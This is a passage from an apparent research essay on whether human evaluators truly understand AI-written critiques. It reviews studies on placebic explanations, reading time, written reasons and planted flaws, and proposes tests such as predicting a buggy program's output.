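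Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016) reports the results, again on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, people rated their understanding at 2.42 when scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.79 when scientists did not. In a later experiment, the researchers reminded participants that a description is not an explanation, and the ratings were closer, at 2.10 and 1.90. Another experiment found no sign that people claimed to understand only because of social pressure. In *Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture*, Fullerton, Sloman and Chan found the effect in China too.

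The explanation had to be accessible. The average rating was 1.93 when scientists understood the phenomenon and could share their knowledge, 1.77 when they understood it but the government kept their knowledge secret, and 1.63 when they did not understand it. An evaluator can usually ask an AI critic for more detail, so the critic's explanation is usually accessible. The essay *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* predicts that such illusions will grow as information becomes easier to get. However, Sloman and Rabb's experiments were about human scientists, and an AI critic may not have the same effect.

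The effect is also small. Even in the first experiment, most people knew they did not understand the glowing rock. The mere presence of a knowledgeable critic is unlikely to persuade a baffled evaluator that they have understood, though it could persuade one who is unsure.

### Reasons that contain no information

A critique normally gives a reason, and the presence of a reason can matter more than its content. In 1978 the psychologist Ellen Langer and her colleagues had a researcher approach 120 people at a library copying machine and ask to go first. When the researcher had five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed without being given a reason, 94% agreed when the reason was "because I'm in a rush", and 93% agreed when it was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone who wants to use a copier.

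The empty reason helped only with small requests. When the researcher asked to copy 20 pages, it worked no better than giving no reason. The experiment also measured compliance, which is weak evidence about understanding, since people can let someone go first without believing anything in particular. Still, endorsing a critique with one click is a small request, so an empty reason may be enough there too.

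Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, adapted the idea to software. Thirty people used a mock-up of a nutrition app to plan meals for an imaginary mother. Ten got no explanations, ten got real ones and ten got empty ones, such as a statement that the app needed personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". Afterwards, two of the ten people without explanations said they felt they had understood how the algorithm processed the data, compared with six of the ten given real explanations and eight of the ten given empty ones.

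The app recommended salad for lunch, although the mother disliked it. Nobody in the group without explanations chose salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. Those who chose it after empty explanations said they wanted the best result for the mother and gave the algorithm's recommendation more weight than her tastes. Each group had only ten people, all with a background in information technology, and Eiband and colleagues ran no significance tests, so these results are suggestive at most.

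Later experiments had conflicting results. In *Explaining the Unexplainable* (2024), 162 people used an unreliable system on a task whose results were hard to judge, and those who saw potentially misleading explanations trusted it significantly more than those who saw only its predictions. But when Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to tell winning from losing Eurovision songs in *My, my, how can I resist you?*, fewer followed the AI when it gave plausible but bogus explanations. Most relied on their own intuitions. Having an opinion about a song gives people something to weigh a bad reason against, which an evaluator who knows no Python lacks. That could explain the conflicting results, but the experiments also differed in other ways.

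### Length, fluency and references

Difficulty reading a sentence is normally a sign that the reader has not understood it and should reread it. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) describes research suggesting that instant, fluent AI answers weaken such signs, so that people, especially novices, accept answers they should check.

Length has a similar effect. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026), a review of research on AI and self-assessment, describes experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues with 301 participants. Longer explanations made people more confident in an AI system's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Koch suggests that longer explanations also make readers surer of their own understanding, because reading a fluent explanation can feel like understanding it. This is an inference, since the experiments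 measured confidence in the AI's answers, not in the readers' own understanding.

References can add to the impression of quality. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate answers from several AI models in three rounds. Fluent language, tidy structure and plausible-looking citations hid errors from the evaluators, who often failed to separate criteria such as correctness and relevance. They relied more on these surface features as the tasks became denser. The researchers changed the rating forms along with the tasks, though, so density may not have been the only cause.

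Explanations can also persuade people without making them feel that they understand. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates AI answers to science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them to solve. Half the answers were wrong. Five groups of 25 people each saw different material alongside the answers. In the results below, *H* and *F* are the shares of right and wrong answers, respectively, that people judged correct.

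| Shown with the answer | *H* | *F* | *H* − *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 0.08 |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 0.21 |
| A summary of that reasoning | 65% | 52% | 0.12 |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% | 0.17 |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% | 0.21 |

Palod and colleagues concluded that only the two-sided arguments improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. But the model's full reasoning did just as well on *H* − *F*. People who saw the full reasoning accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones, while those who saw both sides also accepted fewer wrong answers. Each *F* rests on only about 100 judgements, so differences of a few points could be due to chance.

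People found the model's reasoning and its summary the least helpful for understanding how it reached its answer. But those who saw the full reasoning accepted more of the right answers than any other group. So evaluators can accept a critique more readily without feeling that they understand it better.

### Better results and poor self-assessment

People who use AI may also misjudge how well they are doing. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people worked on 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with ChatGPT. On average, they got 12.98 right, about three more than an earlier sample of people without AI, but thought they had got 16.50 right.

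Before starting, participants predicted that they would get 15.96 problems right with the AI and that the AI alone would get 16.54. Working through 20 problems therefore made their estimates no more accurate. Their final estimate was almost the same as the score they had expected from the AI alone, which is consistent with judging their own work by the tool's reputation. People with more technical knowledge of AI were more confident and judged their scores less accurately, which is a problem for companies whose evaluators are mostly engineers.

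This experiment had no group without AI, so it could not clearly show that AI had widened the gap. A second experiment, with 452 people, compared groups with and without AI. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, the researchers promised participants extra pay for accurate self-assessments, which gave them a reason to judge themselves carefully. Koch concludes from the two experiments and related work that AI can improve people's results while making their self-assessments less accurate.

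In a study of nearly 1,000 school students, those who practised mathematics with unrestricted access to GPT-4 did 48% better than a control group during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) notes that these students did not recognise that their performance had declined. A GPT-4 tutor designed to protect learning largely avoided the harm to exam results.

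However, the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) cites research in which AI tools reduced people's overconfidence, though they sometimes made self-assessments less precise. Koch describes another study in which explanations improved people's judgement of their own abilities when the explanations made it easy to see how the person's reasoning differed from the model's. A critique could show evaluators such differences by asking them to predict what the code prints before revealing the answer.

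### What people liked and what helped them

Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, compared what people thought of AI explanations with how well those people caught the AI's mistakes. Participants saw 24 photographs of food. For each one, a simulated AI decided whether fat made up more than a given share of the nutrients, and it was right 75% of the time. It explained half of its decisions by showing four similar plates and the other half by listing the ingredients it had recognised. If it had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries, the similar plates could reveal the error.

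In the first online experiment, 183 people saw the correct answer and the explanation, and predicted what the AI would decide. Researchers often test explanations with artificial tasks like this because they are easier to run than real decisions. People predicted equally well with both kinds of explanation (64% correct), but they trusted the AI slightly more when its explanations used example plates, and 62% preferred that version.

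In the second experiment, 102 people had to judge the fat content themselves. Some worked without AI or saw only its recommendations, while 65 saw recommendations with both kinds of explanation. This time the preference reversed, and 63% favored the AI that listed ingredients. They also trusted it more, and 68% found it more helpful.

Yet people caught fewer of the AI's errors with the ingredient lists. When the AI was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% of the time with example plates. When the AI was right, there was no significant difference (81% with ingredient lists and 78% with example plates). Each question had two possible answers, so *H* − *F* was 0.29 with the ingredient lists and 0.41 with the example plates.

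After each question, people rated how much they agreed that they understood how the AI had made its recommendation. Their ratings were higher with explanations than without (3.84 against 3.67 out of 5), but did not differ between the two kinds of explanation. A company that compared the two kinds by asking users whether they understood how the AI made its recommendations would have found no difference. If it had asked which kind they trusted or preferred, it would have picked the one that was worse for catching errors.

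Explanations raised overall accuracy from 68% to 74%, though always following the AI would have given 75%. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both online experiments and got the same main results.

They suggested that the two tasks gave different results because people avoid mental effort when they can. Predicting the AI's decision requires working through the explanation, while someone judging a plate of food can glance at it and accept the recommendation. The ingredient lists took more thought, so people may have skipped the work and concluded that the AI must be competent.

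In a third study, 11 people, mostly graduate students, made the same food decisions in person while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the example plates and ten found them easier to understand, which matched the prediction task but not the online decisions. Eleven people are too few to show that the result had reversed, but the researchers suspected that talking had made the participants think harder. If so, a company that watches its evaluators think aloud may see more careful reviewing than it normally gets. One participant said of the ingredient lists that "you can see what it's detecting but not why", and still found them more trustworthy.

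### Asking evaluators whether they understood

Adding the question "Did you understand why this is a flaw?" to a review form would not identify evaluators who mistake familiarity for understanding, because they will make the same mistake when answering it.

Asking evaluators whether they understood a critique might add little, as the earlier example of 100 evaluators shows. Of the 86 who agreed with the critique, 38 understood the flaw and 48 did not, so someone who agreed had a 0.44 probability of understanding. If all 38 say they understood, and 40 of the 48 also say so because the critique was clear and sounded right, the probability for someone who agrees and says they understood is 38/78, or 0.49. The two answers may not be separate evidence of understanding, because the same fluent wording can produce both.

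An answer of "no" is more useful. The other eight people agreed but said they did not understand, and in this example all eight were right about that. A form with an option such as "I agree, but I could not follow the reason" would identify them with almost no extra effort, as long as choosing it did not count against them.

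## What the time spent on a critique shows

Software can record how long an evaluator had a critique open, so this measure does not rely on evaluators to judge their own understanding. Proposals for checking human oversight often include it. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists the time reviewers spend among the things to verify, along with how often they reject or correct an AI system's output and why. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends tracking the time spent on each item and the number of approvals per hour.

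A very short time spent on a critique can show that the evaluator did not read it, but a long time does not show that they understood it. They may have spent some of that time confused, thinking about something else, rereading the same line or filling in the form.

### How fast a person can read a critique

Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. Most adults read at between 175 and 300. Brysbaert also reports estimates by the reading researcher Ronald Carver for skimming a text to pick up its ideas and for scanning it to find particular words. For a critique of 300 words, these rates give the following times:

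| How the evaluator reads | Words per minute | Time for 300 words |
|---|---|---|
| Slow end of the usual range | 175 | 103 seconds |
| Average | 238 | 76 seconds |
| Fast end of the usual range | 300 | 60 seconds |
| Skimming | 450 | 40 seconds |
| Scanning for particular words | 650 | 28 seconds |

An evaluator who approves this critique after 20 seconds would have had to read 900 words a minute to finish it. That is three times the fast end of the usual range. It is also close to 1,000 words a minute, and according to research that Brysbaert cites, people cannot read faster than that without a severe loss of understanding. At the average rate, the evaluator would read 79 words in 20 seconds.

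A company that wants to catch evaluators who approve critiques without reading them has to set a minimum time. If it flags every approval that took less than 76 seconds, it will wrongly flag everyone who reads faster than average. A 40-second minimum would flag almost nobody who had read the whole text, but it would miss people who had read half of it slowly.

The limit helps little with short critiques. An explanation of the bug in `[[]] * n` might take 25 words, which an average reader finishes in about six seconds. Checking the critique against the work takes longer, but an evaluator may have read the work beforehand.

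An evaluator may understand a critique even if the recorded time is too short for a full reading. A programmer who noticed the shared lists while reading the code may need only the critique's first few words to recognise the same bug. Someone else may have read the critique in an email before opening the form.

The number of critiques an evaluator approves in a day is harder to explain away. A person who reads 300 words a minute without a break can read 480 critiques of 300 words in eight hours. If an evaluator who reads at that speed approves 960 in the same time, they can't have read more than half of them in full, no matter where they did the reading.

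### Two minutes, with and without reasons

*Think Before You Accept* shows that students who spend the same amount of time on AI suggestions can behave very differently. Students in the study received eight AI writing suggestions, half of them deliberately flawed. One group only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while the other also had to write a reason for each decision. The table shows the median time students took to make all eight decisions.

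| | Accepted all eight | Rejected at least one |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions only | 53 seconds (20 students) | 121 seconds (45 students) |
| Decisions with written reasons | 123 seconds (10 students) | 297 seconds (54 students) |

Within each group, students who accepted every suggestion were much faster than the others, so time was somewhat informative. But students who wrote reasons and accepted every suggestion took about as long as students who wrote nothing and rejected at least one.

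Suppose a teacher sees only the times and treats anything under 90 seconds as careless. This rule would flag at least half of the students who accepted everything in the group that only made decisions. In the group that also wrote reasons, at least half of the students who accepted everything would pass, because writing the eight required reasons added to their time. A company that adds a comment box to its review form could therefore see its average review time double without any change in how carefully people judge the critiques.

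A selective student could still judge wrongly, rejecting a good suggestion and accepting a flawed one. Students who had to write reasons accepted fewer flawed suggestions, but the researchers could not tell how much of this came from giving reasons and how much from the extra time and effort. They proposed a comparison group that would spend just as long writing something that required no evaluation.

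### Reading while thinking of something else

People can spend time on a text without taking it in. Mézière, Hautala and colleagues (2025), in *Eye-movement markers of mind wandering during reading*, cite research suggesting that readers' minds wander about 20–40% of the time. They pooled eye-tracking experiments, most of which interrupted readers at intervals to ask whether they were paying attention.

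When their minds wandered, people skipped more words and looked at each word fewer times. Yet their reading times were slightly longer on average (by 0.23 of a standard deviation), although this estimate came from only three datasets and the true difference could be zero. A log of reading times would therefore not show which evaluators had been daydreaming.

Their comprehension does tend to be worse. Bonifacci, Viroli and colleagues (2022), in *The relationship between mind wandering and reading comprehension*, combined 73 results and found an average correlation of −0.21. This relationship is weak and would account for only about 4% of the variation in comprehension scores.

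Studies that compare reading time with comprehension have produced mixed results. In *Modeling items for text comprehension assessment using confirmatory factor analysis*, people read short stories and answered questions about details, the main points and what they could infer. For the first two stories, the correlations between reading time and scores ranged from −0.09 to 0.15. However, *A randomized controlled trial to test the effect of simplified guidance*, a study of public advice about COVID-19, found that people who spent longer reading understood the advice better, after the researchers allowed for age, sex and smoking.

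One possible explanation is that some people in the COVID-19 trial barely looked at the advice. Time spent separates people who read a text from people who did not, but it is less useful for comparing people who all read it. Someone who read it quickly may be a skilled reader. *Using measures of reading time regularity (RTR) to quantify eye movement dynamics* notes that better readers tend to be faster, but that reading faster can also reduce comprehension. An evaluator who finishes a critique early may know Python well or may have rushed.

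### Extra effort with little to show for it

People who are paying attention can also spend extra time without learning much. In 1988 the psychologists Thomas Nelson and R. Jacob Leonesio asked some participants to study for accuracy and others for speed. Those aiming for accuracy spent up to ten seconds longer on each item and gave most of the extra time to the difficult ones, but they remembered hardly any more. Nelson and Leonesio called this the "labor-in-vain effect".

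If evaluators behave the same way, they will spend the longest on the critiques they find hardest. An evaluator who spends five minutes on a critique may have been stuck for most of that time, and the time alone does not show whether they eventually understood the critique.

Extra study time sometimes improves recall. In *The Anchoring Effect in Study Time Allocation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked 62 students to learn 20 pairs of unrelated words at their own pace. They told half of the students that people typically spent 15 seconds on each pair, and told the other half 5 seconds. The first group studied each pair for longer (9.4 seconds compared with 6.7) and later recalled more of the words (60% compared with 46%).

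Both experiments tested memory, which is easier than comprehension to improve by repetition. A person can memorise the words "several references to one list" by reading them ten times and still not know what the program will print.

### Looking straight at a gorilla

Eye tracking can show that a person looked at the right place, which timing alone cannot. But people can look at something and still not notice it, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. The review *Inattentional blindness in medicine* describes an experiment by Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe as perhaps the best-known example in radiology.

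In a 2013 study, 24 radiologists searched CT scans of lungs for nodules, small lumps that can be a sign of cancer. The researchers had inserted a picture of a gorilla into the last case. The gorilla was 48 times the size of an average nodule, but 20 radiologists did not report seeing it. Eye tracking showed that 12 of those 20 had looked directly at it.

The experiment shows that looking at something is not enough to notice it. Similarly, an evaluator checking whether a program's variable names are clear could look at `[[]] * n` for a minute without thinking about what it does. The result does not mean that the radiologists would miss most tumours, because a gorilla has no medical significance and they were looking for something else. Other studies in the review used unexpected findings that did matter, such as a large breast mass.

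### Longer reviews that found more

The strongest evidence that time spent is informative comes from the programming experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which participants had to find defects that the supplied checks did not catch. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Their confidence was high in both cases, so time was the better guide.

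However, the extra five minutes may be partly a result of finding a defect. A participant who found one still had to correct it and test the correction, while one who found nothing could move on.

5.8 minutes is also a long time to spend on one short function. A minimum review time based on reading speed would not have flagged a typical failed review. It also would not have flagged the contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review of ChatGPT's code and still missed planted bugs.

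Dissanayake and colleagues looked for better signs of careful checking in participants' typing, eye movements and heart rates. When participants fixed a defect, they had spent 62% of the time not typing, compared with 43% when they missed it. The researchers suggested that people may have stopped typing to read the code or think about unusual cases. Eye movements were less helpful. People who fixed a defect looked at fewer points per minute on average, but those who fixed one defect and missed another looked at more points per minute on the one they fixed. Heart and breathing measurements did not distinguish success from failure.

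A pause in typing is therefore a promising sign, but an evaluator whose mind has wandered is not typing either.

### Using time to find reviews that did not happen

Time records are most useful for removing reviews that cannot have been genuine. In the earlier example of 100 evaluators, 40 understood the flaw. Suppose 20 of the other 60 approved the critique too quickly to have read it. Removing those 20 raises the share who understood from 40% to 50%. The records don't show which 40 of the remaining 80 understood, so the company needs another test for that.

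*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends measuring how many planted errors reviewers detect as well as how long they take. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) compares the median review time with the time available for the decision, which should be longer than a competent reviewer needs. It separately uses planted faults to check whether reviewers are paying attention.

Recorded times can also show that a company gives its evaluators too little time. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites research on patent examiners, who get fewer hours for each application after certain promotions. They then search less for earlier inventions and grant more patents, and the patents they grant are less likely to be valid. A company that gives evaluators 30 seconds for each 300-word critique can conclude from the time limit alone that most of them are not reading the critiques in full.

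Requiring a minimum time does not ensure that evaluators spend it on the critique. If a form locks the "valid" button for 75 seconds, an evaluator who would have clicked after five seconds can answer email until it unlocks, or open ten critiques in separate tabs and approve them all shortly after the 75 seconds are up.

The rule also makes the company's records less useful. An evaluator who might otherwise approve an unread critique after five seconds has to wait, so the critique appears to have received as much attention as one that somebody read at an average speed. A company that records times without enforcing a minimum can still find the five-second approvals, at least until evaluators learn how it uses the records.

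Telling evaluators how long a careful review usually takes might work better. The students in the experiment by Li and colleagues studied for longer when given such a figure, and they remembered more. But they knew that a memory test was coming, so they had more reason to use the time well than evaluators who expect no questions about a critique.

A delay can help if people have something to do during it. Vaughn, Hausman and Kornell (2017) showed people trivia questions for 0, 5, 10 or 30 seconds before revealing the answers. People who had time to try to answer did better on a later test than those who saw the answer immediately, but 30 seconds helped no more than 5. A review form could similarly show the code first and ask the evaluator to look for the flaw before the critique appears. A longer delay might still be worthwhile here, because people given more time in the trivia experiments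 came up with more of the answers themselves before seeing them, and an evaluator given more time might find more of the flaws.

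## Whether edits and written reasons show understanding

A review form can require evaluators to write a reason or correct the work, in addition to clicking a verdict. Reasons matter because an evaluator can reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. *FindTheFlaws* argues that research on AI oversight has mostly scored verdicts and paid far less attention to whether people who reject flawed work have found the actual flaw. If they have not, the same reasoning may lead them to the wrong verdict in harder cases.

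### Right verdicts for wrong reasons

One programming problem in *FindTheFlaws* asks for a program that reads the heights of ten mountains and prints the three greatest. The proposed solution sorts the heights from highest to lowest and then runs this loop:

```python
for i in range(3):
    if i > 0 and heights[i] == heights[i - 1]:
        continue
    print(heights[i])
```

The word `continue` skips to the next pass, so the program prints nothing for a mountain that is the same height as the one before it. If the two highest mountains are both 900 metres and the next is 800, the program should print 900, 900 and 800, but it prints only 900 and 800.

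The researchers had GPT-4 write one argument that this program was wrong and another that it was right. In both, GPT-4 called the check for equal heights unnecessary. In the first, it added that the check might cause wrong output, and in the second, that the check did no harm. An evaluator who writes "the check is unnecessary" could therefore believe either that the program is wrong or that it is right.

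Programmers assessed arguments like these for 648 problems. They found faults in 323 of the arguments that had reached the right verdict, or about half. In most of these cases, only one of the two programmers who read the argument noticed a fault. An AI critique can likewise be right that a program is faulty but wrong about why, and evaluators who agree with its verdict may overlook the bad reason.

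People also find faults in reasoning because they dislike its conclusion. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people who read an AI system's reasoning about moral questions reported more errors when its verdict went against the consensus, even in reasoning where the researchers had planted none.

*FindTheFlaws* also measured how often experts recognised flawed material and how often they described the same error as a reference expert:

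| Flawed material | Recognised as flawed | Same error described |
|---|---|---|
| AI arguments with the wrong verdict on a program | 92% | 60% |
| Sentences about law | 82% | 59% |
| Sentences about surgery | 90% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban grammar | 87% | 87% |

The Lojban expert apparently gave the reference reason for every flawed sentence they caught, while the law experts gave a different reason for more than a quarter of theirs. A different reason may still be right, because a passage can contain several errors, and the researchers relied on an AI model to decide whether two descriptions matched. But the share of different reasons varied so much between subjects that the verdicts alone could not have revealed it. Oliveira and colleagues also found that evaluators who all gave an AI answer the same score sometimes explained that score differently.

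### What students wrote when they had to give reasons

*Think Before You Accept* tested whether writing a reason helps people reject bad AI suggestions. Students on a data science course had 20 minutes to write a short proposal for using data to test their position in a debate about teaching. GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving the proposal, half of them deliberately flawed.

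One flawed suggestion contained a fabricated or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Another recommended an irrelevant data source, a third contained an illogical conclusion from possible results, and a fourth included a structure unsuited to a proposal. An on-screen note warned students that AI content could include mistakes.

The main comparison covered 129 students, whom the researchers had randomly assigned either to give a reason for each decision or only to decide.

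| | Sound suggestions accepted (*H*) | Flawed suggestions accepted (*F*) | *H* − *F* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions only (65 students) | 81% | 65% | 0.16 |
| Decisions with reasons (64 students) | 86% | 41% | 0.45 |

Students who wrote reasons were much better at telling sound suggestions from flawed ones. The small rise in their acceptance of sound suggestions could be due to chance. If accepting a sound suggestion and rejecting a flawed one both count as right, they were right about 72% of the time, compared with 58% for the other group. Someone who accepted everything would be right 50% of the time.

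With a better AI system, the students would compare less favourably with someone who accepted every suggestion. By the formula given earlier, students with these acceptance rates would do better than that person only if fewer than about 81% of the suggestions were sound. For students who gave no reasons, the limit is about 65%. Both figures assume that students would accept the same share of flawed suggestions if they saw them less often.

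Deciding on each suggestion separately did not seem to help by itself. Of the group that had to do this but gave no reasons, 31% accepted all eight suggestions, compared with 32% of a third group that could accept all eight at once.

The reasons were often poor. When students accepted a flawed suggestion, they most often praised it vaguely, with comments such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable". Others applied a general rule without checking whether it fitted the case, as in "extra evidence always nice". Students who accepted the unsuitable structure repeated the AI's claim that it would improve the flow or readability.

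Students also rejected flawed suggestions for reasons that had little to do with the flaw. The most common reason for rejecting the fabricated theory, given by 24 students, was that it contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. For 18 of them, this was the only reason. One asked, "why would I propose evidence that goes against that?" Only 14 students mentioned a factual problem, and some of those had not checked, including one who was "not really sure if it is true".

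The 18 students made the right decision, but their reasoning would probably fail in other cases. They might also reject a real theory that counted against their position, even though a good proposal ought to discuss it, and they would not object to a fabricated theory that supported their position.

Students gave better reasons for rejecting the illogical conclusion. Twenty-two identified the logical flaw, eight called the suggestion unnecessary, and two said it did not fit their argument. This may be because readers can find a logical flaw by thinking about the suggestion, but need background knowledge or a search to recognise a fabricated theory.

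A poor reason does not prove that a student failed to understand. Someone who wrote "I don't need it" may have thought carefully but explained little. But some students wrote "Not really necessary" about every flawed suggestion, which looks more like they were filling in the text box just to move on.

The extra time and effort of writing may explain part of the improvement. Asking for a reason may also have hinted to students that some suggestions might be flawed, but suspicion alone would probably have made them reject more of the sound suggestions too, and they did not. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than students would normally see, so the difference between the groups is more informative than the acceptance rates themselves. The exercise was also ungraded, so students may have put less effort into their reasons.

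The students who gave no reasons left no record of their thinking. The experiment therefore shows that the requirement improved decisions but not whether it improved understanding.

### Accepting, editing and changing one's mind

An edit can seem like a sign of thought because the evaluator has not accepted the AI's work unchanged. Lee and Yu (2026) examined this assumption in *What Does It Mean to Use AI Critically?*, a study of 44 students who used a chatbot for course projects. After receiving a suggestion, the students said whether they would accept or adapt it and explained why.

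The 28 students who adapted suggestions averaged 1.61 on a measure of how critically they evaluated information, compared with 1.44 for the 16 who accepted them. This difference could easily have arisen by chance (*p* = 0.65). But with so few students, the results are also compatible with an advantage of about 0.9 for those who adapted, so they are weak evidence that the groups were equal. The students also chose whether to accept or adapt, and there were no planted flaws to show which choice was better.

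Lee and Yu concluded that students' reasons for accepting or adapting a chatbot's suggestion are better evidence of critical thinking than the decision itself. Some students who accepted a suggestion had considered whether it met their needs, while some who adapted one kept most of it and adjusted it for their audience. Students who accepted suggestions were more satisfied with the chatbot's answers, so an edit may show only that the student liked the suggestion less.

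Edits to code don't necessarily show understanding either. A programmer can copy a critic's correction and change only a variable name, which has nothing to do with the flaw.

Changing an answer after seeing an AI system's is not a reliable sign of understanding either. The teachers in the experiment by Dong and colleagues revised 17% of their ratings where the AI's assessment was correct and 21% where the researchers had planted an error. They revised at similar rates in both cases, even though they had disagreed with the planted errors much more often than with the correct assessments.

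### Choosing before seeing the flaw

*Tampered ML* recorded people's judgements before and after they learned of a flaw. Its validators, who had graduate-level training in machine learning, compared an experimental design from a published paper with a copy containing a planted flaw. They knew that one design had been altered and saw the differences highlighted, but did not know which was the original. They chose the sounder design or marked the comparison unclear, then learned what the flaw was and judged whether it was real and serious enough to matter.

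| First choice | Number of pairs | Later judged the flaw valid |
|---|---|---|
| Original design | 123 | 114 (93%) |
| Flawed design | 73 | 46 (63%) |
| Unclear | 14 | 6 (43%) |
| Total | 210 | 166 (79%) |

Validators chose the original design in 59% of the pairs but endorsed the flaw in 79%. In 52 of the 166 cases where they endorsed it (31%), they had not preferred the original design before they knew about the flaw.

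Some of the correct first choices were probably lucky. If everyone who could not see the problem guessed, about as many would have guessed right as wrong. Since 46 validators chose the flawed design and later endorsed the flaw, about 46 of the 114 correct choices would have been lucky, leaving 68 of the 166 validators (41%) who had recognised the problem themselves. If some validators instead chose the flawed design for a mistaken reason, fewer of the 114 would have been lucky.

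The gap between the two judgements shows that people often agree that a flaw exists when they would not have noticed it themselves, but not that they agreed without understanding it. The description may have taught them what was wrong, as a good critique should, or they may have deferred to it. Asking the same people to choose from a new pair with a similar flaw would help separate the two explanations.

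These figures also don't measure how well experts find flaws in general, because the researchers favoured pairs that strong AI models had failed on. Only one person judged each pair, and some of the planted flaws may not have been real flaws.

### Whether AI evaluators name the real flaw

Researchers have also checked whether evaluators who reach the right verdict name the right flaw. The larger checks have mostly tested AI models, so they do not show how often people would name the right flaw, though the same methods could be used with people.

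*Tampered ML* showed AI models each pair of designs twice, reversing the order the second time. It then examined 8,781 cases in which a model had chosen the original design in only one of the two orders, since the correct choice might have been luck. Another AI model compared the reasoning behind the correct choice with a description of the planted flaw. To count as an exact match, the reasoning had to include the altered detail, what it had been changed to and why the change was harmful.

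In 85.5% of cases, the reasoning met all three conditions. In another 14.4%, it named the right detail but gave a different reason. So most of the correct choices were not lucky guesses. But in every one of these cases, the same model chose the flawed design when the order was reversed, so a model can explain a flaw exactly and still endorse the flawed work in slightly different circumstances.

*RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) did a similar check on 12 AI models that reviewed code for computer hardware. When the models correctly called code faulty, they named the real defect 94% of the time on average. Llama 3.3 70B did much worse. It flagged 74% of the faulty code but correctly explained only 41% of it. It also rejected 41% of the correct code, and a reviewer that rejects so much will catch some faults by accident.

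A check of this kind has to distinguish identifying the specific flaw from making general complaints. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, asked six AI models to review statistical claims. The models criticised every claim, including the valid ones, so the researchers counted a review only if it identified the particular error. One claim's error was a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, when a sample of that size should give one of about 3.5 points. The models nearly always spotted this when they reviewed the claim alone. When the same claim appeared among four conflicting sources, they gave it almost as much weight as a valid one.

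Even a correct explanation may not be what led to the verdict, as *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) cautions about AI evaluators. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes AI judges that reached correct verdicts by repeating a debater's claim as though they had verified it, much as the students repeated the AI's promises. Detailed reasoning does not guarantee understanding either, since some AI critics in that research worked through correct programs step by step, made a mistake, and rejected them.

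It may also matter whether an evaluator gives the reason before or after the verdict. Mahmud found that three of the weaker models became about eight percentage points more accurate, on average, when they had to write the reason first. Telling them to work through the logic after giving the verdict did not help. In 15 responses, a model gave its verdict and then argued for the opposite one. People may behave differently, but a company could easily test this by putting the text box above the verdict buttons on its review form.

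### Four stronger tests

Evaluators could instead repair a flaw, name it before seeing the critique, predict its effect or recognise it in a new case. These tests go from the weakest evidence of understanding to the strongest. The program that prints mountain heights shows how each can go wrong.

An evaluator can repair a flaw without understanding it. Deleting the check for equal heights fixes the program, but GPT-4's argument that the program was correct included the claim that this check was unnecessary. Someone who believed that argument might delete the check just to tidy up. Another person might ignore the faulty code and write a new program from the instructions. Mahmud notes that AI models can pass repair tests for hardware code in this way without understanding the original fault. A critique may also supply the correction, so that the evaluator only has to copy it.

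Asking for the smallest change that works, and why it works, makes rewriting and copying less useful. Some people who understand the flaw will still fail because they do not know the programming language well enough to correct it.

**Naming the flaw before seeing the critique** is stronger evidence because the evaluator has no critique to copy. The scoring has to account for false objections, or someone who lists 20 complaints will have a good chance of including the right one. The three conditions in *Tampered ML* are a useful standard. An evaluator who writes "The check for equal heights looks odd" has identified the right line but has not explained what the check does wrong.

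The test also needs realistic flaws. Mahmud took bugs that AI models had introduced while writing code and compared them with simple bugs planted in the same designs. AI reviewers missed 28 of 504 real bugs but 9 of 504 planted ones, so a test with simple planted flaws may overstate how well evaluators would do in real work.

Failing this test is weak evidence that an evaluator did not understand the critique. Many people who cannot find a flaw themselves will understand it once someone points it out, which is the reason for having a critic. The test mainly measures what evaluators could do without a critic.

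After reading the critique, the evaluator predicts what the program will print for some new heights and says what it should print.

| Four greatest heights | Correct output | Program's output |
|---|---|---|
| 900, 800, 700, 600 | 900, 800, 700 | 900, 800, 700 |
| 900, 900, 800, 700 | 900, 900, 800 | 900, 800 |
| 900, 900, 900, 800 | 900, 900, 900 | 900 |
| 900, 800, 700, 700 | 900, 800, 700 | 900, 800, 700 |

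The loop makes only three passes, so it does not replace a height that it skips. Someone who remembers only that the program "skips duplicates" may think that it moves on to the next height, and so predict 900, 800 and 700 for the second row. The last row shows that a tie does no harm if only one of the equal heights belongs in the top three.

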